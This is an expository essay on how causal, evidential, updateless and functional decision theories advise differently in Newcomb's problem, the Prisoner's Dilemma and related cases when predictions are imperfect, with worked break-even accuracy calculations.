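# How decision theories' advice depends on imperfect prediction of another player's choices

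## Prediction problems and the theories that answer them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory extends the question to several agents, where each one's result depends on what the others do.

Some choices in both fields depend on a prediction. A shopkeeper gives credit to customers she expects to pay, and two drivers approaching a one-lane bridge each have to guess whether the other will stop. The shopkeeper has already acted on her prediction when the customer decides whether to pay, while the drivers are still predicting each other's choices as they make their own. People get such predictions wrong, and the leading decision theories disagree about how much that should matter to the person choosing. They disagree even when the predictions are almost perfect, and the reasons for that disagreement largely determine how their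 advice changes as the predictions get worse.

### Three standard games

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing she does now will change the contents, and she knows all of this. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

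| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The other two games have a second player in place of the predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses to swerve or to dare (drive on). The numbers below are the agent's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

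| Game | Agent's act | Other cooperates or swerves | Other defects or dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | Dare | 4 | 0 |

An act is dominant if it is better than the alternative whatever the other party did or predicted. Two-boxing is dominant in Newcomb's problem, since it pays $1,000 more in each column. Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Chicken has no dominant act, because daring is better if the other driver swerves and swerving is better if the other driver dares.

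An argument from dominance works only if the columns of the decision table are independent of the rows. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and equally wasted if she is going to fail, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying changes her odds of passing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* locates the central dispute in the meaning of "independent". In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice has no causal influence on the forecast but is excellent evidence of what the forecast was, so the columns are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice.

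### Four theories of choice

The theories discussed here all rank options by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. They differ over which probabilities to use and what the options are.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Suppose P(s) is the probability of a state s outside her influence, such as a forecast already made, and V(a, s) is the value of doing act a in that state. The expected value of a is then the sum of P(s) × V(a, s) over all states, where P(s) is the same for every act.

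Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that gives the best expected outcome conditional on her having chosen it. The sum has the same form, except that P(s | a), the probability of s given that she does a, replaces P(s). The weights can now change from one act to another, because an act may be evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in a 1978 paper, described the evidential quantity as an act's "news value". (The calculation needs both acts to have some probability of happening. An agent already certain that she will one-box has no figure for the outcome conditional on two-boxing.)

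In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses among policies instead of acts. An act is what she does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, such as "take one box if I see the million and both if I don't". She follows the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out a later version as a procedure. In that version, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without looking at any input, and picks the best one. When an input arrives, she looks up the corresponding output without further calculation.

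Ranking whole policies is different from ranking each response by itself, even if the agent ignores her observations in both cases. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two answers differ. An agent who works out her answer to heads by itself may choose $10 if she expects that she would have said $10 to tails. An agent who ranks whole policies will see that choosing $20 either way is best.

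Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside a predictor. They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. When an FDT agent considers two-boxing, she therefore imagines her procedure producing "two-box" both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her, and the forecast changing to match.

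### A predictor who is right 99 times in 100

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is correct with probability 0.99, whichever way the agent chooses. A follower of EDT compares the expected payoffs conditional on each act and takes one box. If she one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so she expects $990,000. If she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01, so she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

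A follower of CDT uses the same probability, p, that the box is full for both choices. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes regardless of the predictor's record. She should also expect to find the box empty, because a good predictor will have followed this reasoning.

UDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing because they assign the two options the same expected values as EDT does. A UDT agent observes nothing before choosing that could tell her what the box contains, so each policy here amounts to a single act, and the one-boxing policy has an expected value of $990,000. An FDT agent gets the same two values by considering each possible output of her decision procedure and letting the prediction vary with it.

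Philosophers have argued over these answers for more than fifty years. Besides the payoff table, two-boxers can appeal to an imagined friend who sees into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. The agent already knows this, and it seems odd to reject the advice of a better-informed well-wisher. One-boxers point to the results, since nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and nearly everyone who takes two leaves with $1,000. The standard reply is that the unlucky two-boxers could not have won the million, because their opaque box was empty, and that taking both boxes at least got them the $1,000.

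As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a defender of CDT can agree that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, because the disposition would cause the million to appear. She denies only that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) count this as a defect. They describe a CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure and will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy would inherit the change. After the copying, it would refuse to make the same change, although its preferences were unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers fare, and *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of their proposal, identifies this standard as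 the intuition behind it.

EDT, UDT and FDT have agreed so far, but they disagree in Transparent Newcomb, where both boxes are clear. The predictor puts in the million only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Once the agent sees the million, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. A UDT agent instead evaluates policies using the probabilities she held before looking. The policy "one box if I see the million, both if I don't" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, while always taking both is worth $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see that taking both boxes would give her $1,000 more.

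In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) worked out what the theories recommend in these cases and in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code. The UDT row below is for their updateless form of EDT.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact twin |
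|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| UDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

UDT and FDT have identical rows and differ partly in emphasis. MacDermott and colleagues separate two ingredients: choosing a policy before taking observations into account, and the kind of link that the agent recognises between her choice and everything else. Policy choice alone is enough to win the million. An agent who follows an updateless version of CDT one-boxes in both Newcomb cases, because she sets her policy before the forecast is made and the policy influences it. She still defects against a twin, because she does not cause the twin's policy. To cooperate, she would need to recognise an evidential link or a shared procedure.

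Dai's UDT leans towards an evidential view of consequences, according to LessWrong, whereas FDT builds the shared procedure into something like a causal diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's equations in terms of single acts, but they prefer a formulation over policies and regard the difference as harmless in the problems they treat. Neither theory has a complete formal definition. Nobody has a general method for working out what else would change if a procedure's output changed, so the problem has to supply that information to an FDT agent. For cases with imperfect predictors, the useful distinction is that UDT tells an agent what to do with her observations, while under FDT it matters whether the forecast really depends on how she decides.

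### Predicting and being predicted

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice, but the agent has no one's choice to forecast because the box's contents follow a known rule. In Chicken, each driver has to predict what the other will do, while the other may be predicting them.

These two directions of prediction affect different parts of the calculation. The other party's prediction of the agent affects how the columns of the table vary with the row she picks, while her prediction of the other party determines how likely she takes each column to be to begin with. A CDT agent who cannot influence the other player's choice uses only her own forecast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she doesn't need even that, since she defects whatever she expects. In Chicken she does need it, because she has no dominant act.

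An agent's decision theory may also help her much more with being predicted than with predicting others. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) explains UDT with two kinds of outside party. The first are "telepathic robots", machines whose behaviour depends mechanically on the agent's strategy, even before she has carried it out, and UDT is built to deal with them. The second are players with goals of their own. On AlephNeil's account, UDT gives little help with these players, and the agent must work out what they will do as she would with any other part of her surroundings. But if she knows only what another player wants, predicting that player means solving the player's decision problem, which may in turn depend on a prediction of what she will do.

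In Chicken, being predictable helps an agent who dares. If the other driver predicts the agent perfectly and makes the best reply, the agent gets 4 by daring, because the other driver swerves, and 1 by swerving, because the other driver dares. But the other driver can reason the same way about the agent's ability to predict. If both act on that reasoning, they crash and each get 0, because at least one of them was wrong about how the other would respond.

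None of these problems or theories requires perfect prediction. Soares and Fallenstein hold that it is prudent to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent who will make the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, EDT gives the same advice, since cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4. Dai's original account of UDT also allows for imperfect predictors. In one of his examples, if a fair coin lands heads, the agent must decide whether to hand over $100. If it lands tails, a predictor pays her $10,000 if it forecasts that she would have handed over the money on heads. Dai's agent has to examine the predictor to estimate its accuracy. Paying on heads is the better policy only if adopting it makes the predictor sufficiently more likely to forecast that she would pay.

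The stakes determine how much more likely counts as "sufficiently" more likely, and this threshold doesn't affect what a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. But the accuracy of her own predictions can matter, since she can crash in Chicken if she misjudges the other driver. What should a follower of each theory do when either party may have misjudged the other?

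## What it means for a predictor to be accurate

The predictor who was right 99 times in 100 was that accurate whichever way the agent chose, a condition that is easy to overlook. Without it, a figure such as "90% accurate" fits predictors so different that a follower of EDT should take one box with some of them and both boxes with others.

Nozick (1969) asked the reader to imagine a being that has often predicted her choices correctly, has never been wrong about them as far as she knows, and has often been right about other people, many of them similar to her. Later presentations tend to reduce this track record to a single number. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, starts with a predictor who is 99% accurate. Its case for one-boxing then puts the chance of a full box at 99% for anyone who takes one box, and the chance of an empty box at 99% for anyone who takes both,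 but neither figure follows from 99% accuracy.

### Hit rate, conditional accuracy and responsiveness

The hit rate is the share of all forecasts that are correct, whatever people chose. If 90 of every 100 people take one box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody, without examining anyone, has a hit rate of 90%.

Conditional accuracy is the probability that the prediction is correct given a particular choice, so each choice has its own figure. This predictor is correct for 100% of one-boxers and 0% of two-boxers.

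Responsiveness is how much more likely the favourable forecast is if the agent chooses one way rather than the other. In Newcomb's problem, the favourable forecast is one-boxing, because it puts the million in the box. The predictor here forecasts one-boxing whatever the agent does, so its responsiveness is zero. If she knows how the predictor works, she should take both boxes under all four theories, which pays $1,001,000.

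Let f be the share of people who one-box, a₁ the conditional accuracy for one-boxers and a₂ the conditional accuracy for two-boxers. Then:

- hit rate = f × a₁ + (1 − f) × a₂
- responsiveness = a₁ − (1 − a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − 1

The term 1 − a₂ is the chance that a two-boxer gets the favourable forecast by mistake. Only the hit rate depends on f, the mix of one-boxers and two-boxers in the population. The table shows four predictors facing the same population, in which 90% take one box.

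| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Hit rate | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts one-boxing for everybody | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Better with one-boxers | 95% | 45% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Equally good with both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Too ready to forecast two-boxing | 30% | 90% | 36% | 0.20 |

The first three predictors have the same hit rate but very different responsiveness. The last has a lower hit rate than a coin toss, yet a follower of EDT should still take one box, since she expects $300,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing.

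EDT's calculation uses the conditional figures, a₁ and a₂. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Richard Jeffrey included such figures by adding a second table to the usual payoff table. The second table gives the probability of each state under each act. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) reduces the figures to a single number, the average of the agent's estimates of a₁ and a₂. An average of one half corresponds to zero responsiveness, and a predictor that always predicts one-boxing has this average. According to Lewis, with the usual payoffs, the rival views of rationality disagree even when the average is only slightly above one half.

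### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the gap between these measures to argue, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), that the usual description of the predictor leaves the solution indeterminate. According to the statistician Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Levi took "highly accurate" to mean a high hit rate. If nearly everybody makes the same choice, a high hit rate is compatible with almost any accuracy for the few who choose differently. The usual description therefore doesn't give the accuracy conditional on each choice, which EDT needs.

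Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker as saying that when he first met the problem, he saw nothing puzzling in someone being right 90% of the time. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about nine times in ten. Stalnaker later accepted that he was mistaken about how people choose. But if he had been correct, the forecast would not have varied with the choice, and even a committed follower of EDT should have taken both boxes.

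Neal replies to Levi that it is natural to stipulate the conditional figures, because they describe the predictor's skill regardless of how many one-boxers and two-boxers she meets. That seems right about the puzzle philosophers have been arguing over. Levi's point still matters to anyone who has only the predictor's track record to go on. They need separate results for one-boxers and two-boxers, and if almost everyone has chosen the same way, one of the two figures will rest on only a few cases.

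In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the same session. They gave the right kind of figures, with a separate one for each choice: 92% of people who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. The difference between these rates gives a responsiveness of 0.75. With only about a dollar at stake, 65% of participants took only the uncertain box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal suspects that these rates overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people.

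### Predicting from group statistics

A predictor can be somewhat responsive without reading minds. Neal imagines one who groups people by ordinary facts, such as where they were born or whether they have taken a philosophy course, and knows how often the members of each group take one box.

In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Overall, 15% of people one-box, so a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody has a hit rate of 85% and a responsiveness of zero. If she instead forecasts the majority choice in each group, her hit rate rises only to 87%, but her responsiveness rises to about 0.63, because she is now right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers.

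For simplicity, Neal usually assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. The predictor can achieve this by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. Both conditional accuracies and the hit rate are then 77%. She is wrong more often than if she had forecast two-boxing for everybody, but her forecasts now carry considerable information about what each person will do.

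### From the record to one's own case

An outside observer can find all these figures by counting cases. The agent in front of the boxes needs the probability that the forecast is right about her, given each choice and everything else she knows. Neal connects the two by stipulating that nothing she knows while deliberating should change the probability that the forecast is correct, given her choice. This includes private matters, such as having a headache, having hated a decision theory course or feeling drawn towards one box.

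The difficulty is a case of the reference-class problem, the question of whose record to use when estimating a probability for one individual. Everyone belongs to many groups, so a philosophy student could go by the predictor's record with all participants, with philosophy students, or with philosophy students who have changed their minds twice. Neal's condition holds if the choice of group makes no difference.

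This condition is easy to violate. Neal discusses an example from a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra appears on a game show and is right 99% of the time. A philosophy graduate student competing on the show mentions that Cassandra asked only what she studies. Her classmates have just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000.

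Neal points out that the student could have worked out what was in the box, although the story seems to make fun of two-boxers. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on, so Cassandra almost certainly predicted that she would take both, whatever she did next. For her, the conditional accuracy is near 100% if she takes both boxes and near zero if she takes one. Responsiveness is therefore near zero, even though Cassandra's record is as good as ever, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

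Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just started her course, has never heard what her classmates think, and used to be a military intelligence officer. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what most of them do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be unable to predict what the occasional former intelligence officer will do.

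Neal worked out several cases in which a participant starts with explicit prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule to estimate how accurate the predictor is for her. In one set, the predictor is right 70% of the time and sorts people into two groups of equal size. The participant knows her group and whether she has some trait that the predictor ignores, but she starts with no idea how the trait affects people's choices. If half the population has the trait, her estimate stays at 70%. If only a fifth has it and she is one of them, her estimate drops to about 56% for either choice, because most of the predictor's data come from people without the trait.

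Neal's condition fails in that last case, but EDT's advice doesn't change. Responsiveness is still about 0.12, and one-boxing is worth about $562,000 against $439,000 for two-boxing. Thinking herself unusual changes what an agent who follows EDT should do only if it removes nearly all of the link between her choice and the prediction. It is also harder for her to think herself unusual when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she can suppose that she belongs to an odd group that makes up less than a tenth of the population. If the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, she has to place herself among the strangest one in 10,000.

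The condition holds exactly if the participant has no evidence about which group she is in, or if she knows her group but has no information that distinguishes it from any other. In both cases, the predictor's overall figures are the right ones for her. Neal therefore suggests that a predictor who wants to create a genuine Newcomb problem should keep her categories secret, or choose categories that people know little about. He concedes that nobody can guarantee success, because real people know a vast amount about themselves. For example, a participant might think of an argument for two-boxing that seems new and clever to her, and doubt that anyone could have predicted it.

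In his third example, there is no doubt about what the predictor can do. Half the participants use a random device that makes them one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that does so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee individual draws, so she forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. An observer will find that she correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, which gives a responsiveness of 0.6.

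A participant who has settled on the 0.8 device can deduce that the forecast was one-boxing, so the million is there whatever she does. The forecast will certainly be correct if she one-boxes and certainly wrong if she two-boxes. Her overall confidence in it is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which matches the stated accuracy but gives her no reason to follow the device if it selects one-boxing.

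A participant's choice of device is still linked to the forecast. Users of the 0.8 device collect $1,000,200 on average, and users of the 0.2 device collect $800. A participant who hasn't yet picked a device has strong evidence in favour of the first, but she loses the corresponding evidence about her final act once she has picked.

### The tickle defence

In these examples, the student and the randomizer already know something that reveals the forecast, so their final choices give no further evidence about it. Some defenders of EDT argue that ordinary self-knowledge has the same effect in many supposed counterexamples to the theory.

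The usual example is the smoking lesion problem. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of the pleasure without protecting her from cancer. EDT seems to tell her to abstain, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion.

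The reply, known as the tickle defence, is that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can notice whether she wants to. For example, suppose 100 people feel an urge to smoke and 80 of them have the lesion, while another 100 feel no urge and 10 of them have it. Suppose also that 90% of those with the urge smoke, compared with 10% of those without it, and that within each group smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion.

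Altogether, 73% of the smokers have the lesion, compared with 17% of the abstainers, so smoking is evidence of the lesion in the group as a whole. But Susan has already felt the urge to smoke, and given that urge, her probability of having the lesion is 80% whether she smokes or not. Since smoking adds no evidence beyond the urge, or "tickle", she may as well enjoy the cigarette.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes Ellery Eells's defence of the view that EDT needs no help from CDT as the most thorough one. The paper disputes that view, arguing that CDT gets these cases right without any extra screening procedure. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells as claiming that EDT will give correct advice to an agent who monitors her deliberation properly and so knows what she believes and wants.

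The defence works only if the common cause acts through something the agent can notice before she chooses. Neal describes a version of the lesion problem where this condition fails. The lesion inclines people towards a way of making decisions, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. Everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Everyone also wants to smoke, so Susan's desire to smoke isn't evidence that she has the lesion, and her first evidence is her own decision.

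Eells and Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, both rejected this possibility. Eells argued that rational people will all use the correct decision rule, so the lesion can't work by changing the rule. Neal answers that this requires nobody to have made a mistake about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people must have made one. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and whose decision rule therefore couldn't affect whether they smoked. Neal accepts this for Ahmed's story but thinks we can still imagine a population in which everyone is fully informed.

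His reply matters for Newcomb's problem, where everyone has the same information and wants money, so people who choose differently must reason differently. Whether self-knowledge breaks the link depends on what the predictor detects. If she detects only a first inclination, a participant who can feel that inclination already has the evidence about the prediction that the choice would provide, and EDT will recommend taking both boxes. Ahmed suspected that Shafir and Tversky's participants understood the fictitious program this way, but Neal sees little reason to think they did. If the predictor can also anticipate where a participant's reasoning will lead, including changes of mind, the final choice will still be evidence about the prediction, even for a participant who knows their first inclination.

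### One forecast for everybody

The evidential link doesn't require a forecast about the individual. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, such as all the adults in Toronto. She has already learned from a sample what share of them would take one box. If more than half would, she puts the million in every participant's opaque box. Otherwise, she leaves all the opaque boxes empty. Each participant learns only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%.

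Suppose a participant gives each possibility a probability of one half and regards herself as a typical Torontonian. If the share is 80%, she has a probability of 0.8 of one-boxing, and if it is 20%, a probability of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, given that she takes one box, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Likewise, if she takes both boxes, the probability that two-boxers are the majority is 0.8. From her perspective, the forecast is 80% accurate for either choice and has a responsiveness of 0.6. A follower of EDT will take one box, because one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $201,000.

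An observer who knows the true share would instead put responsiveness at zero, because the predictor is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other. This is the same predictor as the one at the start of the section, which forecasts one-boxing for everybody, except that the participant doesn't know which forecast it makes for everybody, and her choice is evidence about that. The mismatch was reversed with the random devices, where the observer found a responsiveness of 0.6 and the participant knew enough to put it at zero. In both cases, EDT's advice depends on the participant's figure.

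CDT recommends taking both boxes, since one Torontonian's choice can't change the contents. Neal thinks the impersonal problem makes this advice easier to accept, because one-boxers can no longer argue that they end up richer. Within Toronto, either everyone finds a million in the opaque box or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. But across many cities, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, the average one-boxer would still leave with $800,000 and the average two-boxer with $201,000. Whether one-boxers do better therefore depends on which people are compared, which is again a reference-class question.

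In the impersonal problem, evidential responsiveness differs from causal responsiveness. Evidential responsiveness is how much more likely the agent thinks the favourable forecast is given one choice than given the other. Causal responsiveness is how much making that choice instead of the other would raise the forecast's probability. For the Torontonian, evidential responsiveness is 0.6 and causal responsiveness is zero.

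*Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson, 2025) quotes a case that Levi devised in 1982 as a contrast to Newcomb's problem. Someone has drawn one opaque box at random from each of two urns. In the first urn, 10 boxes in 100 contain a million dollars, and in the second, 90 in 100 do. The agent may take either the box from the first urn together with a transparent box that holds $1,000, or the box from the second urn alone. Her chances of getting a million are 10% and 90%, as they would be with a Newcomb predictor who correctly predicts 90% of people whichever way they choose. But here her choice determines which opaque box she receives. Evidential and causal responsiveness are both 0.8, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking the single box.

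In Toronto, some shared influence must link one person's choice to the majority's. Neal suggests the climate, common ancestry or a book from a local bookshop, and admits that nobody could list all the candidates. He argues that if the participant could trace the influence exactly, she would take both boxes whatever it turned out to be, so she should take both without tracing it. Ahmed had already rejected an argument of this kind about the standard problem. The agent's act is evidence about the box only until she learns the cause, so Ahmed regards choosing before and choosing after as different decision problems. He thinks that treating the difference as irrelevant assumes that EDT is false.

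A follower of FDT would ask whether the shared influence amounts to a shared decision procedure. If she grew up in the same climate as the people in the sample, her choice may be good evidence about theirs without their choices depending on the procedure she is now using. If the predictor instead simulates her thoughts, Neal himself recommends taking one box.

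## How accurate a prediction must be to change the advice

With the usual sums of money, the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss for a follower of EDT to take one box. In other problems, the predictor must be much more accurate. The payoffs determine the threshold, and a short calculation gives it for any problem with two acts and two possible forecasts.

### Finding the break-even accuracy

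Suppose the forecast is right with probability p whichever act the agent chooses, where p is her own probability given everything she knows. In each of the problems below, one act gives up some gain and goes with the favourable forecast, as one-boxing and cooperating do. Call this the restrained act and the alternative the greedy act. Two differences between payoffs then matter:

- G is how much more she gets from the restrained act than from the greedy act if the forecast is right in both cases.
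- H is how much more she gets from the greedy act than from the restrained act if the forecast is wrong in both cases.

The restrained act's advantage in expected value is p × G − (1 − p) × H. This is zero at the break-even accuracy, p = H / (G + H). At any higher accuracy, the restrained act has the higher expected value.

In Newcomb's problem, a correctly predicted one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a correctly predicted two-boxer gets $1,000, so G is $999,000. If the predictor is wrong, the two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing, so H is $1,001,000. The break-even accuracy is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005.

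The same calculation gives a break-even accuracy of (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize's value to the large one's. Lewis published this formula in 1979. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, r is 0.001 if the agent values every dollar equally. Lewis notes that r may be somewhat higher if an extra dollar is worth less to a millionaire. For someone who values the million only 100 times as much as the thousand, r is 0.01 and the break-even accuracy is 0.505.

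The condition is simpler in terms of responsiveness. With equal accuracies, responsiveness is 2p − 1, so p exceeds (1 + r)/2 exactly when responsiveness exceeds r. In Newcomb's problem, this version also covers predictors who are more accurate with one-boxers than with two-boxers, or the reverse. An agent who one-boxes gives up the small prize for certain, and responsiveness is how much likelier she is to get the large prize if she one-boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing if responsiveness is greater than r, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Even the predictor in the previous section with a hit rate of 36% had 200 times the responsiveness that EDT requires.

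### Lewis's poor replica

Lewis derived his threshold while arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each of two separated prisoners may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Each prisoner therefore faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

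To show that this replacement changes nothing important, Lewis removes one feature of the original story at a time. The forecast needn't come before the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could have supported one. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her situation. The replica of the agent could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a computer model, but the most easily available one is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

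Another person is usually a poor replica of the agent, but with these payoffs a poor replica is enough to change the advice. The agent only has to think that the two of them will choose alike slightly more than half the time. Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are common in real life, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are.

Lewis's threshold is the accuracy above which the two views of rationality disagree. Below it, both recommend taking the thousand. Lewis would still take the thousand above it, however similar the prisoners were and however certain they were of choosing alike.

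In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines two computers that model him and are each wrong 8% of the time. The first has a perfect model but a fluctuating electricity supply, while the second works as designed but has a crude model. He sees no reason to treat them differently, so he concludes that anyone who would cooperate with the first should also cooperate with the second. Whether the two are equivalent depends on how the errors arise. If the first computer's faults always made it predict cooperation, for example, it would be more accurate when he cooperated than when he defected.

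### A near-copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lewis's conclusion depends on a small r. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used in the first section, a poor replica is not accurate enough. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, so G is 2. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, so H is 5. The break-even accuracy is therefore 5/7, or about 0.714.

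Soares and Fallenstein's opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, which is well above this threshold. A rate of 70% would be just below it, because cooperating would then be worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and defecting 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2.

Responsiveness alone doesn't determine EDT's advice in this version of the game. In Newcomb's problem, the greedy act always adds $1,000, but here defecting adds 2 points if the other player cooperates and only 1 if the other player defects. EDT's advice therefore also depends on which of the agent's choices the other player matches more reliably. Suppose the other player cooperates 90% of the time if the agent cooperates and defects 50% of the time if the agent defects, so responsiveness is 0.4. Cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3, so EDT recommends defecting. If the two percentages are reversed, responsiveness is still 0.4, but cooperating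 is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.4, so EDT recommends cooperating.

A follower of FDT can use the same arithmetic only if the two players choose alike because they run the same decision procedure, or close variants of it. If they choose alike for some other reason, she defects, no matter how often they do so.

### Thresholds for policies

The calculation also works for a follower of UDT, who compares policies using the probabilities she held before observing anything. In two well-known problems, a prediction may need little accuracy to change the advice she gets.

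The coin-toss problem from Dai's original account is usually called counterfactual mugging. If we swap the sides of the fair coin, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 on heads if it predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, so she never had a chance to agree to it, and she gets nothing in return for paying.

Before the toss, paying on tails has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × p × $10,000, and refusing has an expected value of ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000. Paying is better if (2p − 1) × $10,000 exceeds $100, which requires an accuracy p above 0.505. The factors of ½ cancel because the coin is fair. If it landed tails nine times in ten, the agent would be asked to pay nine times as often as she could be rewarded, and the break-even accuracy would rise to 0.545.

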